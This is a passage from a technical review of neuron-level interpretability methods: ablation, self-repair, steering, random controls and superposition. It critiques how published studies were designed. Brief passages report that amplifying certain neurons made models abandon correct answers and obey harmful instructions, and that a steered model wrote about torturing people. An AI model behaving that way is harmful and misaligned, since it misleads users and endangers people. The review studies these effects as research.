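Most of the disagreement comes from averaging accuracy over classes. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. In a hypothetical network with 100 classes, removing a selective unit might lower accuracy by 20 points in one class, while removing an unselective unit lowers it by 1 point in every class. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 points in the first case and by 1 point in the second, so the unselective unit would look five times as important. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that removing selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but they also found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy in the worst-affected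 class.

The classes that lost the most accuracy when a unit was removed were related to what that unit responded to. Removing the waterfall unit, for example, also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. The few classes that gained slightly from a removal were unrelated to what the unit responded to. This pattern is better evidence of specialisation than the size of the largest drop, because the largest drop among 365 classes will always look worse than the average, even for a unit with no speciality. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Five removals lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average and ten by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

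David Bau, who co-wrote that study, published a similar experiment on VGG-16 with colleagues in 2020. When they removed the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 53.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead removed the other 492 units, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%. Within that layer, the 20 units were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising this one class.

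These experiments do not show that a network has to develop selective units. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether it does in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a penalty on selectivity to the loss during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the results show that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes impairs them. *Selectivity considered harmful* also warns that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading, and cites an earlier experiment in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). A trained network may therefore rely on a selective unit to recognise bedrooms even though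 another network could learn to do so without one.

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that help BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, recall facts in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each feed-forward neuron by applying integrated gradients to the probability of the correct answer. Because they varied one neuron at a time, the score equals the effect of removing that neuron. For each fact they kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts. This typically left about four neurons per fact, which they called knowledge neurons.

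Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation, without regard to the derivative, changed it by less than 2%. This comparison is stricter than one with random neurons because it rules out that removing any few highly active neurons would have the same effect. Dai and colleagues also removed 20 neurons associated with a whole relation, such as place of birth. The model's perplexity roughly doubled when predicting places of birth and rose by only about 1% on other relations.

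The experiments support the claim that a few neurons affect how probable a particular answer is. The name "knowledge neurons" also implies that the fact is stored in them. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues challenged this in 2024 by applying the same procedure to a rule of grammar, the agreement in "this dog" and "these dogs". It located a few neurons for the rule, just as it did for facts. Suppressing these neurons changed probabilities, but seldom by enough to change the model's preferred word.

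Niu and colleagues also proposed two tests for edits meant to change a fact. If an edit makes the model say that the capital of Ireland is Cork, the model should also complete "Cork is the capital of ___" with "Ireland", and it should give consistent answers when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt. The edits they examined often failed these tests. They concluded that feed-forward weights store complex patterns governing which words follow which, but that these patterns are not knowledge and the original thesis is at best an oversimplification.

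One answer to the first test is that language models often lack the ability it requires. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" frequently fail to answer questions that require "B is A". An edit that works in only one direction may therefore resemble the way the model stores facts. This answer supports the claim that the method can find where a model produces an answer, but it also supports much of the objection, because what the model stores would then be tied to a particular word order. Requiring a neuron to score highly on several prompts does not resolve the objection either, since differently worded prompts about Ireland's capital still share the words "Ireland" and "Dublin".

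### Compensation by later layers

The damage from removing a component can also be smaller than the component's normal contribution. Tom McGrath and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by removing whole attention blocks from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. When one block was removed, a later attention block often contributed more to the correct answer than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, but it is now more often known as self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass, whereas a monkey's recovery from a brain lesion takes days. The effect appeared even though the developers had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units and so encourages redundancy.

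In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda examined single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, in several families of models. They found self-repair on ordinary text too, but it was incomplete and varied widely between texts. They identified two mechanisms behind it. The final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. In addition, small sets of neurons that normally lower the answer's score lower it less when the answer has less support.

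An invented example shows how normalisation produces self-repair without any spare component. Suppose the final residual stream has a component of 4 in the direction that raises the metric and 3 at right angles to it, so its length is 5, and let the metric be ten times the first component divided by the length:

m = 10 × 4/5 = 8

A neuron supplies 2 of the 4. If the length stayed at 5, removing the neuron would lower m by 4, which is its direct contribution. But removing it shortens the stream to √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, and rescaling then offsets part of the loss, so m falls by only about 2.5, to about 5.5. The methods from earlier sections give different scores. Relevance patching gives 4 because it holds the length fixed. Activation times derivative gives 1.4 because it accounts for rescaling but treats the slope as constant while the neuron is removed.

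In the second mechanism, direct and indirect effects partly cancel. If a neuron adds 4 to the metric and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, removing the first lowers the metric by only 2. Researchers should report 4 if they want the neuron's direct contribution to the output, and 2 if they want the effect of removing it. Self-repair also differs from the redundancy of neurons A and B, which are both active before anything is removed. A backup component may contribute nothing until another component is removed, so no measurement on the intact network would show that it is a backup.

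Some methods avoid the issue by leaving out the later layers. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons related to hate speech in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They averaged the model's last-layer activity over 2,000 hateful comments, fed the average back in as an input, and set each neuron to zero in turn. After each removal, they sent the residual stream from that neuron's layer straight to the final normalisation and the output weights. They scored each neuron by the total change in the log probabilities of a list of hateful words. This score measures a neuron's direct contribution and misses any effect that depends on later layers, including compensation. They ran the whole network when testing the ten highest-scoring neurons, but on only ten sentences, taken from the comments they had averaged.

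### Components whose loss alone is severe

Redundancy and self-repair explain why removing a single neuron usually has little effect, but there are exceptions. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that setting one particular weight of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to zero multiplied its perplexity by about a thousand and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. The critical weight is in the output matrix of an early feed-forward block, so it is one coordinate of a single neuron's output vector. Setting that neuron to zero would therefore also remove the weight's effect. The weight produces one of the enormous, nearly constant values that Sun and colleagues described.

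This neuron is necessary for practically everything the model does, which is a reason not to call it the cause of any particular answer. It is like the transistors in the microprocessor that every game needed in order to start. Mean ablation could distinguish this general role from a specific effect on one answer, because replacing the neuron's activation with its average would leave its fixed contribution almost intact.

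A network's dependence on single units also varies with its training. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. The networks that memorised lost accuracy faster as units were removed in random order. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to removals and their feature maps less selective.

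### Suppressing small sets of neurons

Recent studies of language models mostly remove sets of neurons, from fewer than ten to several thousand. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked six models trivia questions, ten times each, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For every neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream by the length of its block's whole output. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these ratios, with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with a positive weight are the "H-neurons". Llama 3.1 8B has about nine of them, or 0.02 per thousand of its neurons.

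The set works moderately well as a detector. In Llama 3.1 8B it correctly classified 70.1% of trivia answers as true or false, against 56.1% for a classifier built on random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, its accuracy was only 43.1%, lower than that of the random neurons. Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading texts, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

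Gao and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons for these interventions, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the H-neurons. One of the four measures counts every answer that follows the supplied text as compliance, so a model that became worse at reading would appear to improve. They did take general damage into account when choosing the set, by favouring sets whose suppression preserved accuracy on trivia. They also acknowledge that simple suppression does not both reduce hallucinations and keep the model helpful.

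Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models with a stricter labelling procedure and compared the results with removing random neurons from the same layers. In Gemma 3 4B, setting nine H-neurons to zero lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Removing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, only one percentage point less. In MedGemma, suppressing seven H-neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while removing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues regard the effects as statistically significant, but their test compares suppression with the intact model, not with the random removals.

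Removing these neurons also lowered accuracy, though it might have been expected to raise it if they caused false answers. A possible explanation is that the scoring counts a refusal as wrong, so a model that guessed less and admitted ignorance more would score lower. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they say general damage to the model remains a possible explanation.

Their second objection is that the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. Of 22 H-neurons selected for Gemma on three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one of them arbitrarily. Resampling the training data therefore changed the selection. On average, two selections shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron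 was selected for all three sets of questions. The classifier thus detects a real signal, but other neurons could have been used to detect it just as well.

Onami and colleagues removed far more neurons, the top 0.5% for each of seven tasks, including three sets of legal questions. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in most cases, which is a larger drop than a loss of knowledge could explain. One of the tasks, PIQA, offers two answers to each question about everyday physical situations, so random guessing would get about half of them right, but Qwen3-8B scored 0% without the neurons. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring could recognise.

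The random control in this study also changed accuracy more than Onami and colleagues suggest. They describe accuracy after random removals as almost identical to the original, which is true of many of their results, but not all. In Llama 3.1 8B, random removals raised accuracy on one legal test from 25.0% to 46.4% and lowered it on another from 35.0% to 9.8%. These changes suggest that small disturbances affect how the model formats its answers.

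When Onami and colleagues suppressed the neurons selected for one task in Gemma 3 12B and two other models, performance on the other tasks mostly held up. In the two Qwen models, performance collapsed on nearly every task, and the same happened with most of the sets of neurons in Llama and Olmo. Many neurons had ranked highly for all seven tasks, including 2,055 of the 5,570 selected in Llama. Once the researchers excluded these shared neurons, suppressing a set mainly affected the task it was chosen for. Accuracy did not fall substantially when they removed between 1 and 100 of the highest-ranked neurons, but it declined clearly between about 100 and 1,000.

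*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an attempt to exclude such general-purpose neurons from the start. The researchers scored each neuron on questions about everyday life in 16 countries, then subtracted its score on the same items with the question deleted and only the answer options and instructions left. They also discarded neurons that scored highly on a reading exercise in which the answer was always a country's name. Suppressing the remaining set, less than 1% of the total, had these effects on accuracy:

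| Model and test | Original | Selected neurons removed | Random neurons removed (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, cultural questions | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, common sense | 79.7% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cultural questions | 60.2% | 32.2% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 76.7% | 52.0% | 72.8% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy on the cultural questions, so the models could still answer in the right form. The damage was fairly specific to cultural knowledge in Gemma, but in Llama common sense declined almost as much.

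One random set is not enough for comparison because the effect can vary widely between sets. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on a second cultural test averaged 78.3% across the ten random removals, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, against 81.3% for the intact model. A spread this wide would arise if nine of the sets barely changed accuracy and one lowered it by over 20 points, perhaps because it included a neuron whose removal alone does severe damage.

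In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by correlation alone, picking those whose average activity rose with how story-like a text was. They removed these neurons as a set and measured the model's predictions on 394 other texts that people had rated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increase in prediction error had a correlation of 0.65 with the story rating, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same size. On elementary science questions, which do not involve stories, they report little damage from removing features learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as combinations of neurons.

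| Study | Removed | Random control for the removal | Activity-matched control | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Under 0.1% | None reported | No | Considered only when choosing the set |
| Cavus and colleagues | 7 or 9 neurons | Same layers | No | Not tested |
| Onami and colleagues | 0.5% | Whole model | No | Severe in four of seven models until they excluded shared neurons |
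| Cultural understanding | Under 1% | Ten sets | No | Mostly small, but large in Llama |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.9% to 6.9% | Ten sets | No | Little damage to science questions, for learned features |

Removing random neurons is a weak control, because most neurons contribute little to any one text. Liu and colleagues selected their story neurons for being more active on stories, so removing them takes more activity away from stories than from other texts. This alone could explain why predictions worsened more on stories. A fairer control would remove neurons from the same layers that are just as active on stories but no less active on other texts. For a set chosen by activation times derivative, the control neurons would add equally large vectors to the residual stream but have low scores. Cavus and colleagues instead propose removing neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones.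 If that did the same damage, the selected neurons would not be uniquely responsible for the behaviour.

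## Driving single neurons

Setting a neuron to zero has no effect on a text where the neuron is already at zero, so ablation cannot show what the neuron would do if it were active. Driving it can. Experimenters multiply the activation by a factor, add a fixed amount to it, or clamp it, which means holding it at one value whatever the input. The methods have different effects, as these invented activations show:

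| Natural activation | Multiply by 2 | Add 3 | Clamp at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying a neuron's activation strengthens its existing effect but does nothing if the neuron is inactive. Adding to the activation or clamping it can activate the neuron on texts where it is normally inactive. Clamping also stops the neuron from responding to the input, as mean ablation does. With any of these methods, trying several values shows whether the output changes gradually or only past some threshold, and trying both increases and decreases shows whether the neuron promotes an answer or opposes it.

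### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). The model was a recurrent network that read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and carried a memory of 4,096 numbers from each step to the next. Its units are the entries in that memory, not neurons in a feed-forward block.

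The training data had no labels showing which reviews were positive. Radford and colleagues later trained simple classifiers on the contents of the memory and noticed that one unit closely followed sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

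Radford and colleagues then let the model write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1. At 1 it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote "A waste of time and money." Recordings alone could not have established this influence. However, the evidence is a set of sample reviews, and they did not compare the unit with others. Some of the negative samples also contained praise, which they thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

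They also suggested that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers on the same model's memory with and without the unit.

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
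| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |

They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the short reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Only about one random set in 40 would include the sentiment neuron, so its presence cannot explain why most sets did better. Other units evidently contained much of the same information.

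This does not contradict the experiment with generated reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only from the classifier's inputs, so the language model still ran intact. Some of the information in other units may even have come from the sentiment neuron at earlier steps. Testing whether the model needs the unit to write a consistently positive or negative review would require removing it while the model is writing.

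### A neuron that promotes state capitals

Arora and colleagues drove a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a transformer trained for conversation. An automatically generated description links the neuron to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The test had 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, in this case from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

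For each question, they multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The description applies to the neuron's negative activations, so adding a positive amount would have weakened the neuron's usual effect, whereas doubling the activation strengthens it.

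The error is informative because a damaged model might give any wrong answer, but this one gave the result of the first step without completing the second. If the neuron promotes capitals, the change presumably happens as the factor falls below 1. Zero ablation would then show much of the effect, and the intermediate factors would also show how far the activation has to fall before the answer changes. The same search found three other neurons with "capital" in their descriptions, which may be why driving this one did not change every answer.

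### A sweep of every neuron in a model

In 2026, the website Neuron Personas published the results of pushing each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time. After each push, the experimenters asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. The rest were normal replies, incoherent replies, and replies in which the model was still an assistant but had changed in some way.

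The site's introduction does not name the model or the people who ran the sweep. It also does not give the strength of the push, describe any controls, or identify who or what sorted the replies into categories. The neuron count matches Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, but another model could have the same dimensions.

These omissions make the 3.9% hard to interpret. It is the share of pushes that produced a persona, so the 34,220 replies could come from as few as 17,110 neurons, if each produced one in both directions, or as many as 34,220 (7.7% of the total). The figure presumably also depends on the strength of the push. Adding vectors of the same length in random directions would be a useful control. If 3% of those also produced personas, most of the 34,220 replies would reflect a general effect of disturbing the model rather than anything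 particular to the neurons. With nearly 900,000 replies, even a rare side effect would produce thousands of striking examples.

A single question also cannot show whether a neuron specifically affects how the model describes itself. A neuron whose output vector promotes words about ships might make the model claim to be a sailor, but it might equally make the model mention ships in a recipe.

### Measured pushes and random controls

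Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, report the strength of the push and compare it with pushes on random neurons. They wanted to make a fictional chat character in Qwen3.5-4B more emotionally distant. To drive a neuron with output vector v, they add this amount to its activation at every token position in the prompt and the reply:

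added activation = d × M / |v|

Here |v| is the length of the output vector, M is the median length of the residual stream after that layer, and d is the dose. The push adds a vector of length d × M to the residual stream, so at a dose of 0.3 the added vector is 30% of the stream's median length for every neuron in the layer.

Chawla and Dhiman first tried four neurons from Neuronary, a public catalogue of neurons that supposedly produce particular behaviours. None worked as intended. "Partner" inserted words such as "partner", "Sleepy" added talk of sleep, "Second Guesser" repeated the prompt or abandoned the character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive, incoherent text. The researchers then wrote eight pairs of replies, each with one guarded and one eager reply, and looked for neurons whose activations differed between the two. This led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9. Three language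 models rated the resulting replies for distance on a scale from 1 to 5, with no information about which neuron, if any, the researchers had pushed.

| Condition | Average distance, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| No push | 1.08–1.17 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.17–2.00 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.58–2.96 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.08–3.29 |

Neuron 7515 clearly had more effect than the three random neurons. But one of the three raised a rater's average by nearly half as much as neuron 7515 did, so comparing neuron 7515 only with the undisturbed model would have exaggerated its specific effect. Three random neurons are also too few to show how unusual neuron 7515 is among the 9,216 in its layer.

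The push also affected answers to "what is 9 times 6". The character answered correctly in all three trials without the push, in eight of nine with random neurons pushed instead, and in only one of three with neuron 7515 at a dose of 0.3. Some replies avoided the question with remarks such as "Who cares about math". This could be emotional distance or a loss of usefulness, and the distance ratings cannot separate the two.

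The effect also depended on context. On ordinary assistant tasks without the character, a dose of 0.3 lowered the warmth rating only from 3.28 to 3.06. The name "distance neuron" would therefore be too general.

### Large pushes

At a dose of 0.5, replies became vaguer rather than more distant, and pushing a random neuron by −0.5 made the output collapse. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) studies when driving a neuron controls a behaviour coherently and when it only destroys the output. Liu relates the effect to the angle between the residual stream and the neuron's output vector, which shrinks as the push gets stronger.

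A simplified case shows why this angle matters. Suppose the residual stream has length 1 and the push adds a vector of length d at right angles to it. The sum has length √(1 + d²), and the next layer divides by that length before using the result. The original vector therefore shrinks to length 1/√(1 + d²), and the added vector to d/√(1 + d²).

| Dose d | Remaining size of the original vector | Size of the added vector |
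|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

At a dose of 3, later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text is, so the reply can hardly depend on the question. Dilution cannot fully explain the loss of coherence that Chawla and Dhiman observed, since the original vector keeps 89% of its size at a dose of 0.5. Another likely reason is that the later layers were never trained to handle such a vector at every position, so they may respond to it erratically.

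### Control and normal use

Even a push that leaves the output coherent does not show that the neuron contributed to the model's normal answer. Suppose that a neuron's activation on ordinary texts ranges from 0 to 3, and that the metric on one text is

m = 2 − ReLU(h − 4)

A positive m favours the correct answer. If h = 1 on this text, the results are as follows:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
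| Sensitivity at h = 1 | 0 |
| Remove the neuron (h = 0) | m stays at 2 |
| Double its activation (h = 2) | m stays at 2 |
| Clamp it at 10 | m falls to −4 |

The experimenter can reverse the answer by driving this neuron, although the neuron has no effect at any value it takes in normal use. A later neuron with a threshold could produce this curve, because it would not respond until the first neuron's activation passed 4. The sensitivity at h = 1 is correctly zero, but it does not indicate the large effect at higher activations. A researcher who used activation times derivative to choose neurons for steering would therefore never select this one.

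The conclusion would change if the neuron reached 10 on other texts, because the push would then recreate a value that the network does use. The neuron might well influence answers on those texts, though still not on this one. Researchers can check this by recording the neuron's activation on many texts and comparing the pushed value with the neuron's usual range. Even a value within that range can create an unusual state. When a neuron is naturally very active, other neurons in its layer that respond to the same texts are usually active too, but a push raises one neuron alone. Similarly, a current passed into an animal's brain can activate cells in combinations that no natural stimulus would produce.

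The capital neuron is more likely to contribute to the model's normal answers than most neurons in the sweep, because it was already active on the questions, it had a high attribution score, and the experimenters at most doubled its activation. The sweep was designed to find replies that the model would not normally give. A neuron that makes a model claim to be a sailor when driven may play no part in its usual reply that it is an AI.

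Driving a neuron throughout a reply also has effects that build on one another. Once the model has written "I am a sailor", those words become part of its input, and it may stay in that role without any further push. The derivative of the first word's score does not include this, so it can differ greatly from the effect measured by driving the neuron, even when the push is small. Switching off the push after the first few words would show how much of the later text still depends on it.

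Controlling a model's output by changing a neuron does not show how the model behaves normally, although some popular accounts treat it as evidence of that. Klement's *It's not you, it's your AI* describes an experiment by Park and colleagues (2026) in which changing one neuron in each of several open models could reverse their investment recommendations. Klement concludes that every language model has investment biases. Other studies may support that conclusion, but this result does not, because changing a neuron could make even an unbiased model recommend a particular share. Bias in normal use has to be measured with the neurons left unchanged.

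*Chatbot AI trở nên độc ác* (VTC News, November 2026) reported a similar misreading. A user of the social network X increased the activation of one neuron in Qwen3.8 27B, and the model wrote about torturing and burning people. Another user asked whether this might be an honesty neuron, as though increasing its activation had exposed the model's hidden intentions. The article noted that nobody had independently confirmed the result and that the text was not evidence of a real wish to cause harm.

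## Why single neurons may be the wrong units

A researcher can differentiate the metric along any direction in a layer's activity, or remove or drive the activity along that direction. The direction doesn't have to be a single neuron. Doubts about choosing neurons predate these methods.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local from distributed representations. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Distributed representations generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas includes many of the same units, the network will now also tend to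 predict that gorillas like onions. Sharing units also causes interference, because learning about one thing can disturb what the network has learned about another. Patterns at right angles to each other would prevent both the interference and this kind of generalisation.

The chapter appeared in a two-volume work edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). In another chapter, Paul Smolensky distinguished a neural interpretation of such networks from a conceptual one. In *Proper treatment of connectionism*, he points out that training examples specify only inputs and outputs, not what a hidden unit should do. Training therefore leaves both kinds of representation open.

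Szegedy and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) tested whether single units are more meaningful than other directions. They compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of a layer's units. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared features such as a round top stroke, just as the top images for a unit did. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

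The evidence is weaker than the conclusion because it rests on judging images by eye, with no count of how often a direction looked meaningful. A simple alternative explanation is that a trained layer gives similar images similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. The test may therefore be unable to detect a real difference between units and random directions.

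However, when Bau and colleagues tested units against labelled concepts in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), the study that removed the ski-resort units, they found many single units that matched concepts such as "tree", although nobody had taught the network those concepts. In 2017, they had compared a layer's original units with the directions produced by randomly rotating its axes, and found that far more of the units matched a concept.

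### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

The choice of directions affects attribution as well as interpretation. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and the metric's derivatives with respect to them are 1 and −1. Activation times derivative gives scores of +1 and −1. The same state can also be described along the two diagonals of the plane:

| Axis | Activity along it | Derivative along it | Score |
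|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | √2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | √2 | 0 |

The scores total zero in both descriptions, but they are divided differently. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives scores of cos 2θ and −cos 2θ, so some rotation can produce any pair of opposite scores between −1 and 1. The summation property does not help us choose between sets of axes, because the scores have the same total for every perpendicular set.

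The results of ablation also depend on the choice of axes. If the metric is m = h₁ − h₂, removing neuron 1 lowers it from 0 to −1, but removing the activity along either diagonal leaves it at 0. In terms of neurons, two strong effects cancel, while in terms of the diagonals, the layer is active only in a direction that does not affect the metric. Both descriptions are correct, so preferring one requires a reason beyond the arithmetic.

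### The nonlinearity and the neuron basis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when a network's architecture gives a reason to prefer particular axes. A transformer's architecture gives no such reason for the residual stream. If we rotated every vector that enters the stream and reversed the rotation in every weight matrix that reads from it, the stream's coordinates would be completely different, but the model would compute the same output. Training may still favour some coordinates, as it apparently did in Llama 2, whose residual stream has enormous values at fixed coordinates.

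Inside a feed-forward block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the coordinates first changes the result. For example, ReLU turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along the diagonals, the same sums have coordinates 0 and √2. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues say a layer like this has a privileged basis. In a gated block such as Llama's, Swish and the multiplication also act on each neuron separately.

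This answers the objection about coordinates for activations inside the block, but not for the block's output. A privileged basis only makes features more likely to line up with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues stress that they often do not. The nonlinearity also affects only how the activations are computed. Later layers receive only the sum h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, which is the same whichever axes we use to describe the activations. A neuron is therefore a natural unit for describing what the block computes, but the rest of the network may use combinations of neurons.

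### Superposition

One reason to expect such combinations is that a network may have too few neurons to give each feature its own. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", though Elhage and colleagues found no definition that fully satisfied them. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classifies superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which can also occur when there are fewer features than neurons.

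Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network. Its input consists of five features, x₁ to x₅. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five values into a point h in two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x₅u₅

recovered xⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ · h + bⱼ)

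Here uⱼ is the direction for feature j, and bⱼ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared error, with more weight on errors in the more important features.

When all five features were usually present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

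The table lists the readings uⱼ · h for the pentagon when each feature present has a value of 1 and every direction has length 1.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only feature 1 is present, ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a negative constant first can remove the two readings of 0.31. The constant also lowers the reading for feature 1, but longer direction vectors can partly make up for that. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the highest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are rare if features are rare. Two or more features occur together in about 8% of inputs when each is present 10% of the time, and in 81% when each is present half the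 time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows the trade-off exactly in a smaller case. Two features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU decoder recovers both correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and it misses both. The expected squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected squared error of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. A linear decoder could recover only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features were. Superposition in these models thus depends on sparse features and a nonlinearity that filters out the interference. It also depends on the features' importance, because the most important ones keep their own dimensions until sparsity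 is quite high.

The two dimensions in the pentagon are not strictly neurons, since no nonlinearity acts on them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks with ReLU neurons in the hidden layer, including one with 40 neurons trained to output the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron responded to a single feature when each feature was present at least 30% of the time, and to many features when each was present 0.1% of the time. At frequencies in between, some neurons in a network responded to one feature and others to many, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. Many neurons combined one strong feature with several weak ones. Nearly all the inputs that activate such a neuron most would contain its strong feature, so a researcher who looked only at those inputs would think the neuron had one meaning.

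### The derivative with respect to a neuron in superposition

Strengthening a feature moves many neurons at once. If uⱼᵢ is the coordinate of feature j's direction on neuron i, the chain rule gives

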